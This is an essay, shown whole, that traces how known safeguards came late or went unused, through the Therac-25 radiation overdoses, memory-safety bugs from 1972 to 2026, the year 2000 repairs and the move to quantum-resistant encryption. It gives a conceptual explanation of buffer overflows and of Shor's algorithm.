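The Therac-25 accelerated electrons into a high-energy beam. For tumours near the surface, doctors used the electrons directly, and magnets swept the beam across the treatment area so that it was spread out to a safe strength. For deeper tumours, the machine fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays. A cone-shaped filter then evened out the X-rays and absorbed most of them, so X-ray mode needed an electron current about 100 times as strong as electron mode did.

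The equipment for both modes sat on a turntable, which rotated the right parts into the beam's path. In a third position, a mirror and a light helped the operator line up the patient, and the beam was supposed to stay off. The main danger was that the machine would fire the strong current used for X-rays with the turntable in the wrong position, sending a concentrated beam into the patient.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, had built two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, with the French firm CGR. Both were older CGR machines with a computer added for convenience, and they kept the industry's standard hardware interlocks. The Therac-20 had separate circuits to monitor the spreading of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of the computer. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and replaced many of these interlocks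 with software checks. It began selling the machine in late 1982, and eleven went into hospitals and clinics.

One programmer wrote the software over several years, adapting code from the earlier models. When AECL analysed the machine's safety in March 1983, it left out programming errors on the grounds that testing and field use had reduced them. The analysis did cover computer errors caused by faulty hardware. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion but gave no justification.

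### Six overdoses

On 3 June 1985 a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia, had electron treatment after surgery for breast cancer. She felt intense heat and told the technician, "You burned me," but the technician said that was not possible. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. A normal treatment is about 200 rads, and 1,000 can kill if it reaches the whole body. She lost her breast and the use of her arm and shoulder. Still asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it, and its engineers replied three days later that it could not. The patient sued that autumn, but AECL still did not investigate.

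On 26 July, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did, and the same thing happened four more times. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. She died of her cancer in November. If she had lived, she would have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation.

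AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton fault. It suspected a small switch that sensed the turntable's position, modified the switch system in September, and told hospitals that, according to its analysis, safety had improved at least 100,000-fold. The clinic's consultant recommended a separate position sensor that did not depend on the computer. In November Canada's radiation regulator asked for one too, and for dose faults to force a full restart. AECL did not fit the sensor. Instead of requiring a restart, it cut the number of times an operator could press "proceed" from five to three.

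In December 1985 a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. Hospital staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They also wrote to AECL, which replied in February that no malfunction could have caused the damage and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The staff believed this partly because AECL had claimed a 100,000-fold improvement in safety. The patient later needed skin grafts and survived with minor disability.

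The next two accidents happened in Tyler, Texas, with the same operator. On 21 March 1986 the operator typed "x" for X-ray, then corrected it to "e" for electron. The machine stopped and displayed a dose far below the prescribed one and the message "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so the operator could not hear or see the patient. The operator pressed "proceed". The patient, already burned, was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. He had received perhaps 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and died five months later. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault and reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, recalled them saying they knew of no other overexposures. The engineers suggested an electrical problem, but an outside firm found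 none, and the hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April.

Four days later the operator made the same correction, and the machine displayed the same message. The beam struck the side of another man's face, and he died on 1 May. Hager took the machine out of service and worked with the operator until they could trigger the fault at will. AECL failed to reproduce it until Hager explained that the operator had to edit the prescription quickly.

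On 15 April AECL wrote to its customers, telling them to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape over the contacts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard. In May the FDA declared the machine defective and demanded a plan to correct it.

The FDA and AECL were still negotiating over that plan on 17 January 1987, when a second patient in Yakima received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. He already had terminal cancer and died in April from complications of the overdose. AECL's quality assurance manager said the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the accident, but nobody had installed them. In February, US and Canadian regulators had AECL tell hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment.

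Most of the safeguards in the final plan were well over a year old as proposals:

| Safeguard | First proposed | Installed |
|---|---|---|
| Turntable sensor independent of the computer | September 1985, by Hamilton's consultant | AECL's target was August 1987 |
| Full restart after a dose fault | November 1985, by Canada's regulator | AECL's target was August 1987 |
| Hardware circuit that stops the beam after one dangerous pulse | June 1986, by AECL | AECL's target was August 1987 |
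| Hardware backups for beam spreading and energy selection | 1988, in AECL's final safety report | AECL's target was mid-1989 |

Some hospitals acted sooner. By mid-1986, the Vancouver clinic had added its own interlock, which checked the electron current. AECL called it redundant, but other users disagreed.

### The editing fault

AECL traced the Tyler deaths to the way its program handled corrections. When the operator reached the bottom of the screen, the program recorded that the prescription was complete, loaded the settings for the chosen beam, and began to set several magnets, which took about eight seconds. The program was supposed to check for edits throughout that time, but because of a mistake it stopped after the first part of the delay.

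Suppose the operator reaches the bottom of the screen at second 0 with "x" entered by mistake, moves the cursor up at second 4, types "e", and is back at the bottom by second 7. A separate part of the program reads the "e" and turns the turntable to the electron position. The part that loaded the beam settings does not detect the change, so the settings are still those for X-rays, even though the screen shows the corrected prescription. Leveson and Turner note that the software appears to have had no check for this mismatch. The patient then receives the strong current with no target or filter in its path.

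An operator who typed slowly would not trigger the fault, because the program detected edits made after the eight seconds were over. The machine therefore became more dangerous as operators grew more skilled. The dose display gave no warning, because the intense beam overwhelmed the measuring instruments, which then registered a low dose.

### The counter that returned to zero

The second Yakima overdose came from a different fault. While the operator prepared a treatment, the program ran a set-up routine several hundred times. Each pass added 1 to a variable called Class3. Another part of the program checked the turntable's position only if Class3 was not zero.

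Class3 occupied one byte of memory, which can hold only the whole numbers from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to 255 returns it to 0:

| Pass | Value of Class3 | Turntable check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | runs |
| 255 | 255 | runs |
| 256 | 0 | skipped |
| 257 | 1 | runs |
| 512 | 0 | skipped |

In Yakima, the operator had left the turntable in the mirror position. When the operator gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable into the treatment position, the variable Class3 was zero. The program detected no fault and allowed the beam to fire at full energy with neither the target nor the spreading magnets in place.

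If the "set" command came at a random moment, it would coincide with a zero about once in 256 times. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to a 1995 book on software safety, that the software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. So either operators seldom gave the command with the turntable out of place, or an overdose also required other conditions. An FDA official thought the same fault had probably caused the Hamilton overdose eighteen months earlier.

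AECL corrected the error by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on every pass. One guess, in lecture notes from NYU, is that the programmer used a counter because adding 1 took slightly less memory than storing a fixed value.

### Blown fuses in Chicago

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, wondered whether the centre's Therac-20, an older model, had the same editing fault. The centre trained students on the machine, and whenever a new class started, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. Borger found that the students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and that certain sequences of edits blew the fuses.

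The Therac-20 contained the same programming error that had killed two people in Tyler. But when the error occurred, the machine's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. Some fuses blew, but no patient was harmed.

Those circuits also hid the error. The problem looked like a nuisance, so nobody had reason to investigate the software, and AECL could reuse code from the Therac-20 without knowing that its safety had depended on the hardware. Leveson argues that AECL confused reliability with safety, taking the software's good record as evidence that it was safe. A medical physicist who reviewed the accidents wrote that people in the field had perhaps "been spoiled by this success", meaning the excellent record of earlier machines.

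AECL's reasons for leaving out the interlocks are less well documented than the consequences. Leveson and Turner say that AECL decided not to duplicate all the existing safety hardware because the computer could do the monitoring. They add that companies were increasingly deciding such hardware was not worth its cost, or trusting software more. Saving money may have mattered as much as past success, but AECL did cite experience in the field as a reason to exclude programming errors from its 1983 safety analysis.

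The Therac-25 clearly shows that protection can be lost after it has been invented and installed. People who expect safeguards to arrive in time usually assume that safeguards accumulate. But a working safeguard prevents the accidents that would show why it is needed, so a later designer who sees only the good record can mistake it for an unnecessary expense. Leveson and Turner's rule is that no single failure, including a software error, should be able to cause an accident. Boeing also broke this rule when it let MCAS rely on one sensor.

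The case also suggests that people can't rely on learning from failure without a way to share reports. No hospital saw more than two of the six overdoses, and AECL told at least one hospital that there had apparently been no similar cases elsewhere. US rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries to the FDA.

### What makers must show today

A defender of the expectation can point to a good deal of evidence that the accidents changed medical software. In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report such incidents to the manufacturer and the FDA, and by 1993 the FDA had extended its procedures and guidelines to cover software. For the Therac-25, the FDA had required only a notice that the machine was substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

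The FDA now expects much more before a sale. Its officials describe the current rules in FDA's *Final Guidance* (2023), a webinar about guidance that replaced a 2005 version. A maker must first judge how much harm a software failure could cause, without counting any safeguards. If death or serious injury is a probable risk, as it would be for a radiation machine, the FDA recommends its fuller set of documents:

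- a table of foreseeable hazards, with the measure that controls each one
- the software's requirements, structure and detailed design
- test plans and results for individual units, for units working together, and for the whole system
- a list of known bugs the maker has not fixed, with the reason for leaving each one.

In 1986, by contrast, AECL told the FDA that it had no single test plan or report for the Therac-25's software. The guidance only makes recommendations, but the FDA's quality rules require makers to have procedures for validating a product, including software validation and risk analysis, according to RAPS, a body for regulatory professionals.

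Makers can also follow IEC 62304, an international standard that defines common processes for developing and maintaining medical software (IEC, 2006). According to the Johner Institute, which advises device makers, they must sort software into three classes by the harm it could do, and unclassified software goes into the strictest class. The software vendor IntuitionLabs says makers must assume the software will fail when they classify it. AECL would have struggled to defend its figure of one in 100 billion under that rule.

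It is less certain that these rules would have prevented the accidents. Medical Device HQ, a site that explains the standard to developers, doubts that it would have prevented all of them. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, calls the FDA's later follow-through weak and says that software still often replaces hardware interlocks in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants. Leveson also argues that nearly all accidents involving software come from wrong requirements, while most standards mainly check that the code meets the requirements its makers wrote. The article is an expert's judgement, with no count of interlocks removed or accidents prevented, and it came out before the 2023 guidance.

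Better rules also took a long time. In 2001, fourteen years after the last Therac-25 accident, another maker's radiation equipment was involved in overdoses to 28 patients in Panama, five of whom died, according to teaching notes by Saltzer (1996, later updated). The FDA's 2005 guidance and the IEC standard came only after that. The standard is now ageing, and in July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that a second edition might not appear until 2029.

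### The four dates

The dates differ between the Therac-25 and the machines before it:

| Event | Older machines, including the Therac-20 | Therac-25 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers recognised the hazard | by the 1970s | by the 1970s |
| A safeguard existed | by the 1970s | by the 1970s |
| The safeguard was in general use | standard before the Therac-25 | about August 1987, with further hardware due by mid-1989 |
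| First serious harm | none known from the editing fault | 3 June 1985, in Marietta |

The older machines had hardware interlocks before the danger arose. The Therac-25 did not get them until more than two years after it became dangerous, although engineers had known how to build them for at least a decade.

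## Memory errors in software, 1972 to today

A memory error is a bug that makes a program read or write a part of the computer's memory that it shouldn't. Nearly every large software company has shipped memory errors, so they are harder to dismiss than the Therac-25, which came from a single manufacturer that sold eleven machines. Specialists understood the danger by 1972 and already had a way to prevent it, yet memory errors still let attackers take over computers today.

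### Twelve characters in a space for eight

The best-known memory error is the buffer overflow. Suppose a program asks for the user's name and reserves eight bytes of memory for it, called a buffer, with one byte for each character. The next four bytes hold the address of the instruction to run after reading the name. A user types "Christabella", which has twelve letters, and the program copies them all without checking the length.

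| Part of memory | Purpose | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes 1–8 | the user's name | empty | Christab |
| Bytes 9–12 | address of the next instruction | 4200 | ella |

The computer now treats "ella" as the address of its next instruction, which most likely crashes the program. An attacker would choose the last four characters to form the address of instructions the attacker has already placed in memory, often in the buffer itself. The computer then runs those instructions with all the permissions the program had.

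The safeguard is to compare the length of the input with the size of the buffer before copying. Some programming languages do this automatically, but C, the language of Unix and much of Windows, leaves it to the programmer. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) looked back at Multics, a 1960s operating system written in the language PL/I. They judged that a programmer would have to work very hard to create a buffer overflow in PL/I or to avoid one in C.

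### The Air Force report of 1972

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers. It commissioned a study of the dangers, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972). One flaw Anderson described was in an operating system that moved information between its own memory and a user's without properly checking the addresses. A user could overwrite part of the system with new code and "seize control of the machine".

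The security specialist Adam Shostack quotes this passage in *Buffer Overflows and History* as evidence that people understood overflows by 1972. The passage concerns a bad address, however, rather than the excess data involved in an overflow. Anderson's account of a test attack on a Honeywell computer is closer to an overflow. The attackers could write programs only in restricted versions of BASIC and FORTRAN. One method they considered was to fill a FORTRAN array (a numbered list of values) with data from a file until the data ran past the end of the array. They couldn't, because FORTRAN checked references to arrays in the main program and the operators had removed the features that might have evaded the check.

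The attackers instead used a FORTRAN command that jumped to whatever address a variable held. They set the variable to the address of an array they had filled with instructions. They then exploited a second flaw to collect other users' names and passwords. A commercial system therefore had a working check against overflows in 1972, but the check did not make the system secure.

Anderson thought much of the research the study recommended should have been finished long before, at lower cost, and blamed the delay on a lack of interest.

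### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program written by Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, began copying itself across the internet. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* reports that it reached thousands of machines and disrupted normal work for many days.

The worm got in partly through fingerd, a small program that answered requests for information about a computer's users. Fingerd read each request with gets, a standard C function that never checks the length of its input. The program had set aside 512 bytes for the request, and the worm sent 536.

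Sixteen years after the Air Force study described this hazard in print, some of the people running the machines had still not heard of it. Paul Vixie, an engineer at the computer maker DEC, called the fingerd bug "a big surprise" in a message quoted in Appcanary's *A tale of two worms, three vulnerabilities, and one National Security Agency*. He had long known about another flaw that the worm used, in the mail program sendmail, and had assumed it was common knowledge.

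Within weeks, the US defence research agency DARPA set up an emergency response centre, CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT collected reports of security flaws, warned the software's makers and told the public about fixes. Hospitals with a Therac-25 had lacked a central place to send reports.

### Find and patch

CERT helped to organise the "find and patch" approach that most of the industry still follows. Someone finds a flaw in a program already in use and reports it. The maker writes a correction, and users install it. This applies learning from failure to security, and it works best when the person who finds the flaw means no harm and users install the patch quickly.

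In 2001 a worm called Code Red spread through an overflow in Microsoft's web server software, and another damaging worm, Nimda, followed two months later. In January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, sent all employees a memo titled "Trustworthy Computing", in which he told them to fix security problems rather than add features when they couldn't do both. Microsoft then paused work on Windows for several weeks while its programmers took security training and searched their code for flaws.

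A year after the memo, the Slammer worm infected about 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes, through an overflow in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier. In 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Both attacks succeeded because many users had not installed the patches.

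Find and patch did lead to better general defences. Shostack credits open discussion, particularly a 1996 article by Aleph One that explained step by step how to exploit an overflow. In response, engineers built protections into compilers (the programs that translate source code into machine instructions) and operating systems. One protection puts a secret value just before the stored address and stops the program if the value has changed. Another stops the computer from running instructions stored in memory meant for data. By 2008, when Shostack was writing, these defences were widespread. They make an overflow much harder to exploit but don't remove it, and attackers have found ways around both.

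The method did much less to stop programmers from writing new memory errors. In 2019 Microsoft engineers reported that such errors accounted for about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company had fixed each year since 2006. In 2020 Google's Chrome team reported a similar share among serious flaws in its browser. Patching may still have reduced the total harm without changing the mix of flaws. But seventeen years after the memo, memory errors were still the largest source of flaws at Microsoft, though the Air Force had read about them in 1972.

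Patching also takes people's time. Now that AI models can find flaws by the thousand, open-source maintainers have become a major bottleneck, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*.

### Why known safeguards went unused

Speed was one reason programmers left out length checks. A check takes a little time, and a program may run it millions of times a second. Anderson documents this attitude toward a related flaw. Many systems did not erase memory between users, so one user could read what another had left behind. The fix was simple, but most users would not accept the slower performance.

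Old code was another obstacle to switching to safer languages. By the time of the 2001 worms, companies had decades of code written in C and in C++, a later language with the same weakness. Rewriting all of it in a safer language would have cost a great deal and introduced other kinds of bugs.

The market gave software makers little reason to pay these costs. Buyers could compare programs' features and prices but couldn't see which length checks were missing. Software licences usually excluded liability for damage, so customers bore most of the loss from an attack, and strangers bore some because infected machines went on to attack others. The expectation that safeguards will arrive before danger rests partly on the premise that unsafe products do not sell, but Windows sold extremely well throughout these years.

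Programmers had few practical safeguards for the most demanding code. Most languages that prevented memory errors were too slow for an operating system or gave programmers too little control over the hardware, although engineers did write Multics, an operating system, in a safer language in the 1960s. These limits don't excuse the overflow in fingerd, which read one short line at a time and didn't need to be especially fast. Its programmers could have prevented the overflow by reading the line with a standard C function that takes a maximum length.

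### Android and memory-safe languages

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. Google began writing new parts of it in Rust, a memory-safe language (one designed to rule out memory errors). Rust's compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory and adds length checks where errors can't be ruled out in advance. Rust programs run about as fast as C++ programs, so Google could use Rust for low-level components it would otherwise have written in C++.

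About 21% of new native code (code compiled to run directly on the processor) in Android 13 was in Rust, according to *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (Google, 2022). By then, nobody had found a memory vulnerability in Android's about 1.5 million lines of Rust, though Google did not expect the number found to stay at zero.

Over the following years, memory flaws became much less common across the whole system:

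| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Memory vulnerabilities in Android per year | 223 in 2019 | under 50 by 2024 |
| Share of all Android vulnerabilities | 76% in 2019 | 24% in 2024, under 20% in 2025 |

The Hacker News (2025) gives the yearly counts. *Google's Shift to Rust Programming Cuts Android Memory Vulnerabilities by 52%* reports the fall in share from 76% to 24%, and the 52% in its title is the difference in percentage points. Google's Jeff Vander Stoep announced the 2025 share in *Rust in Android*. The counts are better evidence than the shares, because a share can also fall when people find more flaws of other kinds.

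Google achieved this without rewriting all its old C and C++. Vander Stoep attributes the gains to preventing flaws in new code. If old code had kept producing flaws at its former rate, cleaner new code could hardly have reduced the total by more than three quarters in five years. So old code, one of the main reasons for delay, may have been a weaker excuse than it seemed.

Google also found that its Rust code had about a thousandth as many memory vulnerabilities per line as its C and C++ code. The gap is probably too large to be explained by people having had longer to search the older code. Engineers rolled back Rust changes only a quarter as often and spent 25% less time reviewing them. The Hacker News quoted Vander Stoep as saying that "the safer path is now also the faster one". Engineers could now adopt the safeguard without slowing down their programs or their own work.

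Even so, the old errors have not gone. Google's Android update of November 2026 fixed 216 vulnerabilities, including a critical one that could let an attacker run code on a phone without any action by its owner (Abdullahi, *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities*, 2026). The December release fixed 85 more. One was in a decoder for MPEG-2, a video format from the 1990s, which could write outside its part of memory and let an attacker run code remotely (RodHat, *Android 17 QPR2*, 2026). Google had no reports of anyone exploiting any of the 85, so the fixes seem to have come before any attacks this time, at least for phones whose owners install the update. Both totals include flaws of every kind, so they don't show whether the share of memory errors kept falling in 2026.

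### Machine-checked proofs in 2026

A more thorough safeguard is to prove mathematically that a program cannot make a memory error. This idea is also old. Anderson cited work from as early as 1967 on proving programs correct. For decades, such proofs took too much work to be practical for ordinary software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

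In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would make such proofs much cheaper (*Prediction*). A language model may write nonsense, but a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid step, and the model can try again. Less than a year later, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, shared components that programmers use to build larger programs (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

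The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. These tests can only sample the possible inputs. There are about 18 billion billion inputs of just eight bytes, and a computer trying a million a second would need almost 600,000 years to test them all. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a mathematical statement that the program will finish without a crash or memory error on every input under 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote the proofs, and a proof checker called Rocq verified them.

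The work took a few weeks and covered 239 of these tests (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). The proofs came to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). That is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, but the two are hard to compare because seL4's covers much more of what the program is supposed to do.

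Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text files, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Users of the library can benefit from the fix even if they never use the proof.

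The proofs cover only programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for a type of processor called RISC-V, within a mathematical model of Linux. Most personal computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. On 30 October the security firm Zellic announced a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux (Leip, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, 2026). Zellic believed it was the first proof of its kind to be published.

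A proof also covers only the property someone chose to state. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Leveson made a similar point about medical software, where most accidents come from wrong requirements. This problem matters less for memory errors than for most bugs, because "never write outside the buffer" is an unusually clear requirement. It would matter much more for a program that has to give good medical advice.

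### The four dates

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Engineers recognised the hazard | October 1972 at the latest, in the Air Force study |
| A safeguard existed | by 1972, in languages that checked array references |
| The safeguard was in general use | partial defences by about 2008; memory-safe languages still only partly adopted in 2026 |
| First serious harm | 2 November 1988, with the Morris worm |

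Engineers recognised the hazard at least sixteen years before it first caused serious harm, in the Morris worm of 1988, and they had a safeguard throughout that time. Even partial defences took up to twenty years after the worm to come into general use. Memory-safe languages have still not come into general use, thirty-eight years after it.

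## The year 2000 bug and the move to quantum-resistant encryption

Software engineers left memory errors in their programs for decades after learning how to prevent them, but they have sometimes acted before harm occurred. In the late 1990s they repaired the year 2000 bug, a fault in how computers stored dates, and 1 January 2000 passed with little disruption. They are now replacing the encryption that protects most internet traffic because a large enough quantum computer could break it, although nobody has built one yet.

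### Two digits for the year

In 1992 Mary Bandar of Winona, Minnesota, aged 104, received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds. A computer had stored her year of birth, 1888, as "88" and subtracted that from 92 to get an age of 4. The story comes from *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), a lecture by a software engineer who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the bug.

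Most programs that stored years this way assumed that every year began with 19, which worked until they had to process a date in 2000. To find the age of a child born in 1995, a program would subtract 95 from 0 instead of 1995 from 2000. A bank card that expired in "00" would seem to have expired in 1900.

Two-digit years made sense in the 1960s, when programmers often kept data on punched cards with room for only 80 characters. Alan Greenspan, who wrote programs with two-digit years before he ran the US Federal Reserve, told Congress that he had never imagined the programs would last more than a few years.

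Some people did foresee the year 2000 problem. According to a timeline in Time, Robert Bemer and 47 other computer scientists began lobbying for four-digit years in 1960. In 1967 the US National Bureau of Standards, under pressure from the Pentagon, kept two digits. Time's *The History And The Hype* credits Bemer with the earliest published warnings, in 1971 and 1979, and says they were ridiculed.

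The 1971 warning was easy to miss. *What's the Date?*, published in a journal of the computer maker Honeywell, is mainly about whether to write the day, month or year first. A note at the end says that the American standard allowed two-digit years and that "extreme caution should be exercised" when machines process them, but it doesn't mention the year 2000.

*Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, explains why so few people worried. Programmers expected the problem to disappear as companies and governments updated their hardware and software. This is almost exactly the expectation that safeguards will arrive in the normal course of development, and it was wrong. Organisations bought new computers, but programmers kept writing years with two digits, partly so that new programs could work with old data.

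### The repair

Large-scale repair began around 1995. A few organisations had started earlier, including the New York Stock Exchange, which had finished a seven-year, $30 million project by 1996. But in a British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995, 70% of IT managers and only 15% of senior managers were fully aware of the problem, and only 8% of the organisations had fully checked their systems. By 1997 most audit firms had told clients that they would not approve their accounts without proof that essential systems could handle the date. Thomas says this set off a flurry of activity.

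Engineers first had to find every program and device that used dates, but many companies had lost track of their own software. Thomas once addressed 60 IT directors from one large British group and found that none was confident they could rebuild the key systems without introducing errors.

The most thorough repair was to store all four digits of the year, but every connected program and file then had to change too. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept two digits and added a rule for choosing the century. A program might treat 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Windowing only postponed the problem, in this example until 2020, which the program would treat as 1920.

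The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on fixing the year 2000 bug. Worldwide estimates range from $300 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas warns that the evidence for them is poor. The cost of repairing a line of code fell from $1 or $2 in 1996 to a few cents as programmers built better tools, which helped countries and companies that started late.

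Some systems still failed on the day. Thomas lists fifteen nuclear reactor shutdowns in four countries, power cuts in Hawaii and a customer in New York State billed $91,250 for a video that appeared to be a century overdue. A faulty repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), found that engineers had quickly corrected most of the hundreds of reported problems and that none had caused serious disruption.

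A more serious failure occurred in nine British hospitals, where a program called PathLAN miscalculated pregnant women's dates of birth from January 2000, and therefore their babies' risk of Down's syndrome. More than 150 women received wrong results, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The fault was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies born with the condition.

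### Did the repair prevent a disaster?

The Senate committee concluded that the threat had been real and the spending necessary. In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2004) argues instead that most of the money was wasted, and that organisations should have fixed a few critical systems in advance and the rest when they failed.

Both sides had earlier work to defend. Thomas had sold year 2000 services, the committee had spent almost two years urging people to prepare, and Quiggin had published sceptical articles before 2000.

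The evidence that the fault was dangerous comes mainly from tests. Britain's defence ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have disabled ships' steering and fire detection. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear plant set its computers' clocks forward to January 2000, and the reactor shut down. This test also partly supports Quiggin, who points out that engineers already expected software to be unreliable and designed critical systems accordingly, because shutting down is the safe way for a reactor to fail.

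Quiggin also bases an argument on Gartner's estimate that 35% of year 2000 failures would occur during 1999, as programs began to handle dates in the following year. The consulting firm's estimate left about twice as many failures for 2000. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system during 1999, Quiggin says, the best forecast for 2000 was no such failures, even without further repairs. But many organisations had already repaired their most important systems by then, so the lack of reported failures was weak evidence of how unrepaired systems would behave.

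The comparison between countries is harder to dismiss. Quiggin says that Italy repaired only critical systems, and its official committee first met in February 1999. Eastern Europe did almost nothing, yet neither suffered noticeably more than the United States. The committee found this somewhat surprising and suggested that late starters had borrowed American tools, that multinational companies had prepared their foreign branches, and that many organisations had set their clocks back. Quiggin replies that if borrowing worked so well, Australia should have done it too.

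Italy did spend money, however. The international body that coordinated the work compared spending in 1999 with the number of telephone lines, as a rough measure of how many computers a country had:

| Country | Spending in 1999 | Telephone lines | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | about $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | about $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | about $38 |

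Comparing a single year probably makes Italy's spending look closer to America's than it was. The research firm that supplied these figures put total American spending at $134 billion, or nearly $780 per line. If Italy spent little before 1999, the United States outspent it by up to eight to one over the whole period, with no obvious difference in the result.

Some of the fear was exaggerated. Forecasters had expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips, the small computers inside equipment such as lifts and pumps, to fail, but tests in late 1999 suggested 0.001%. Three weeks before 1 January 2000, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, gave "reasons not to panic" after examining the university's systems. He complained that many organisations had spent a fortune on the problem but refused to share what they found.

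Quiggin attributes the overspending to managers' incentives. A manager who proposed waiting for failures would get little credit for the savings, but would be blamed heavily, and perhaps sued, if something broke. If nothing went wrong at New Year, a manager who had repaired everything could credit the repairs.

Quiggin is probably right that much of the work could have waited. Over 70% of companies in American surveys said they had met year 2000 faults before the date, and the public had noticed almost none of them. But waiting to fix a system until it fails only works if somebody notices the failure. PathLAN kept running and produced believable results, so nobody knew it was faulty until the babies were born. The repairs prevented thousands of faults, some of them dangerous, but the experience of Italy and Eastern Europe makes it doubtful that they prevented a general collapse.

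### Why a quantum computer would break today's encryption

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have had no previous contact communicate secretly. One of the main methods, RSA, relies on multiplication being much easier to do than to reverse. A website's owner picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product. Anyone can encrypt a message with the product, but decrypting the message requires the primes. In the common version, RSA-2048, the product has up to 617 digits (Farkas, 2026, *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*). No known method lets an ordinary computer find the primes in any useful time.

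In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. His method relies on finding a repeating pattern. For example, when the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on) are divided by 15, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, repeating every four steps. Half of four is two, and 2 squared is 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. Larger numbers need an extra step to extract the factors, and some starting numbers fail, but the principle is the same.

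For a 617-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer's qubits can represent a combination of many values at once, so it can compute the remainders for a huge number of powers together. It then makes the wrong pattern lengths cancel out, so that a measurement is likely to reveal the right one. A variant of Shor's method breaks elliptic-curve encryption, the other main public-key method, which relies on a different hard problem.

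A future quantum computer could expose messages that people send today. A browser and a website use public-key encryption at the start of a connection to agree on a secret key, then encrypt everything else with that key. Someone who records the whole connection can't read it now, but a quantum computer could later work out the key from the recorded opening and decrypt the rest. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The White House executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gives it as one of the reasons for acting now.

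Public-key methods also produce digital signatures, which prove that a website or a software update is genuine. An attacker with a quantum computer could forge them and send computers a false update. Recording data in advance doesn't help with this attack, so new signatures only have to be in place by the time such a machine exists.

### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a test of whether an organisation has started changing its encryption early enough. Let x be the number of years its data must stay secret, y the number of years the change will take, and z the number of years until someone has a quantum computer that can break its current encryption. If x + y > z, the organisation is already late.

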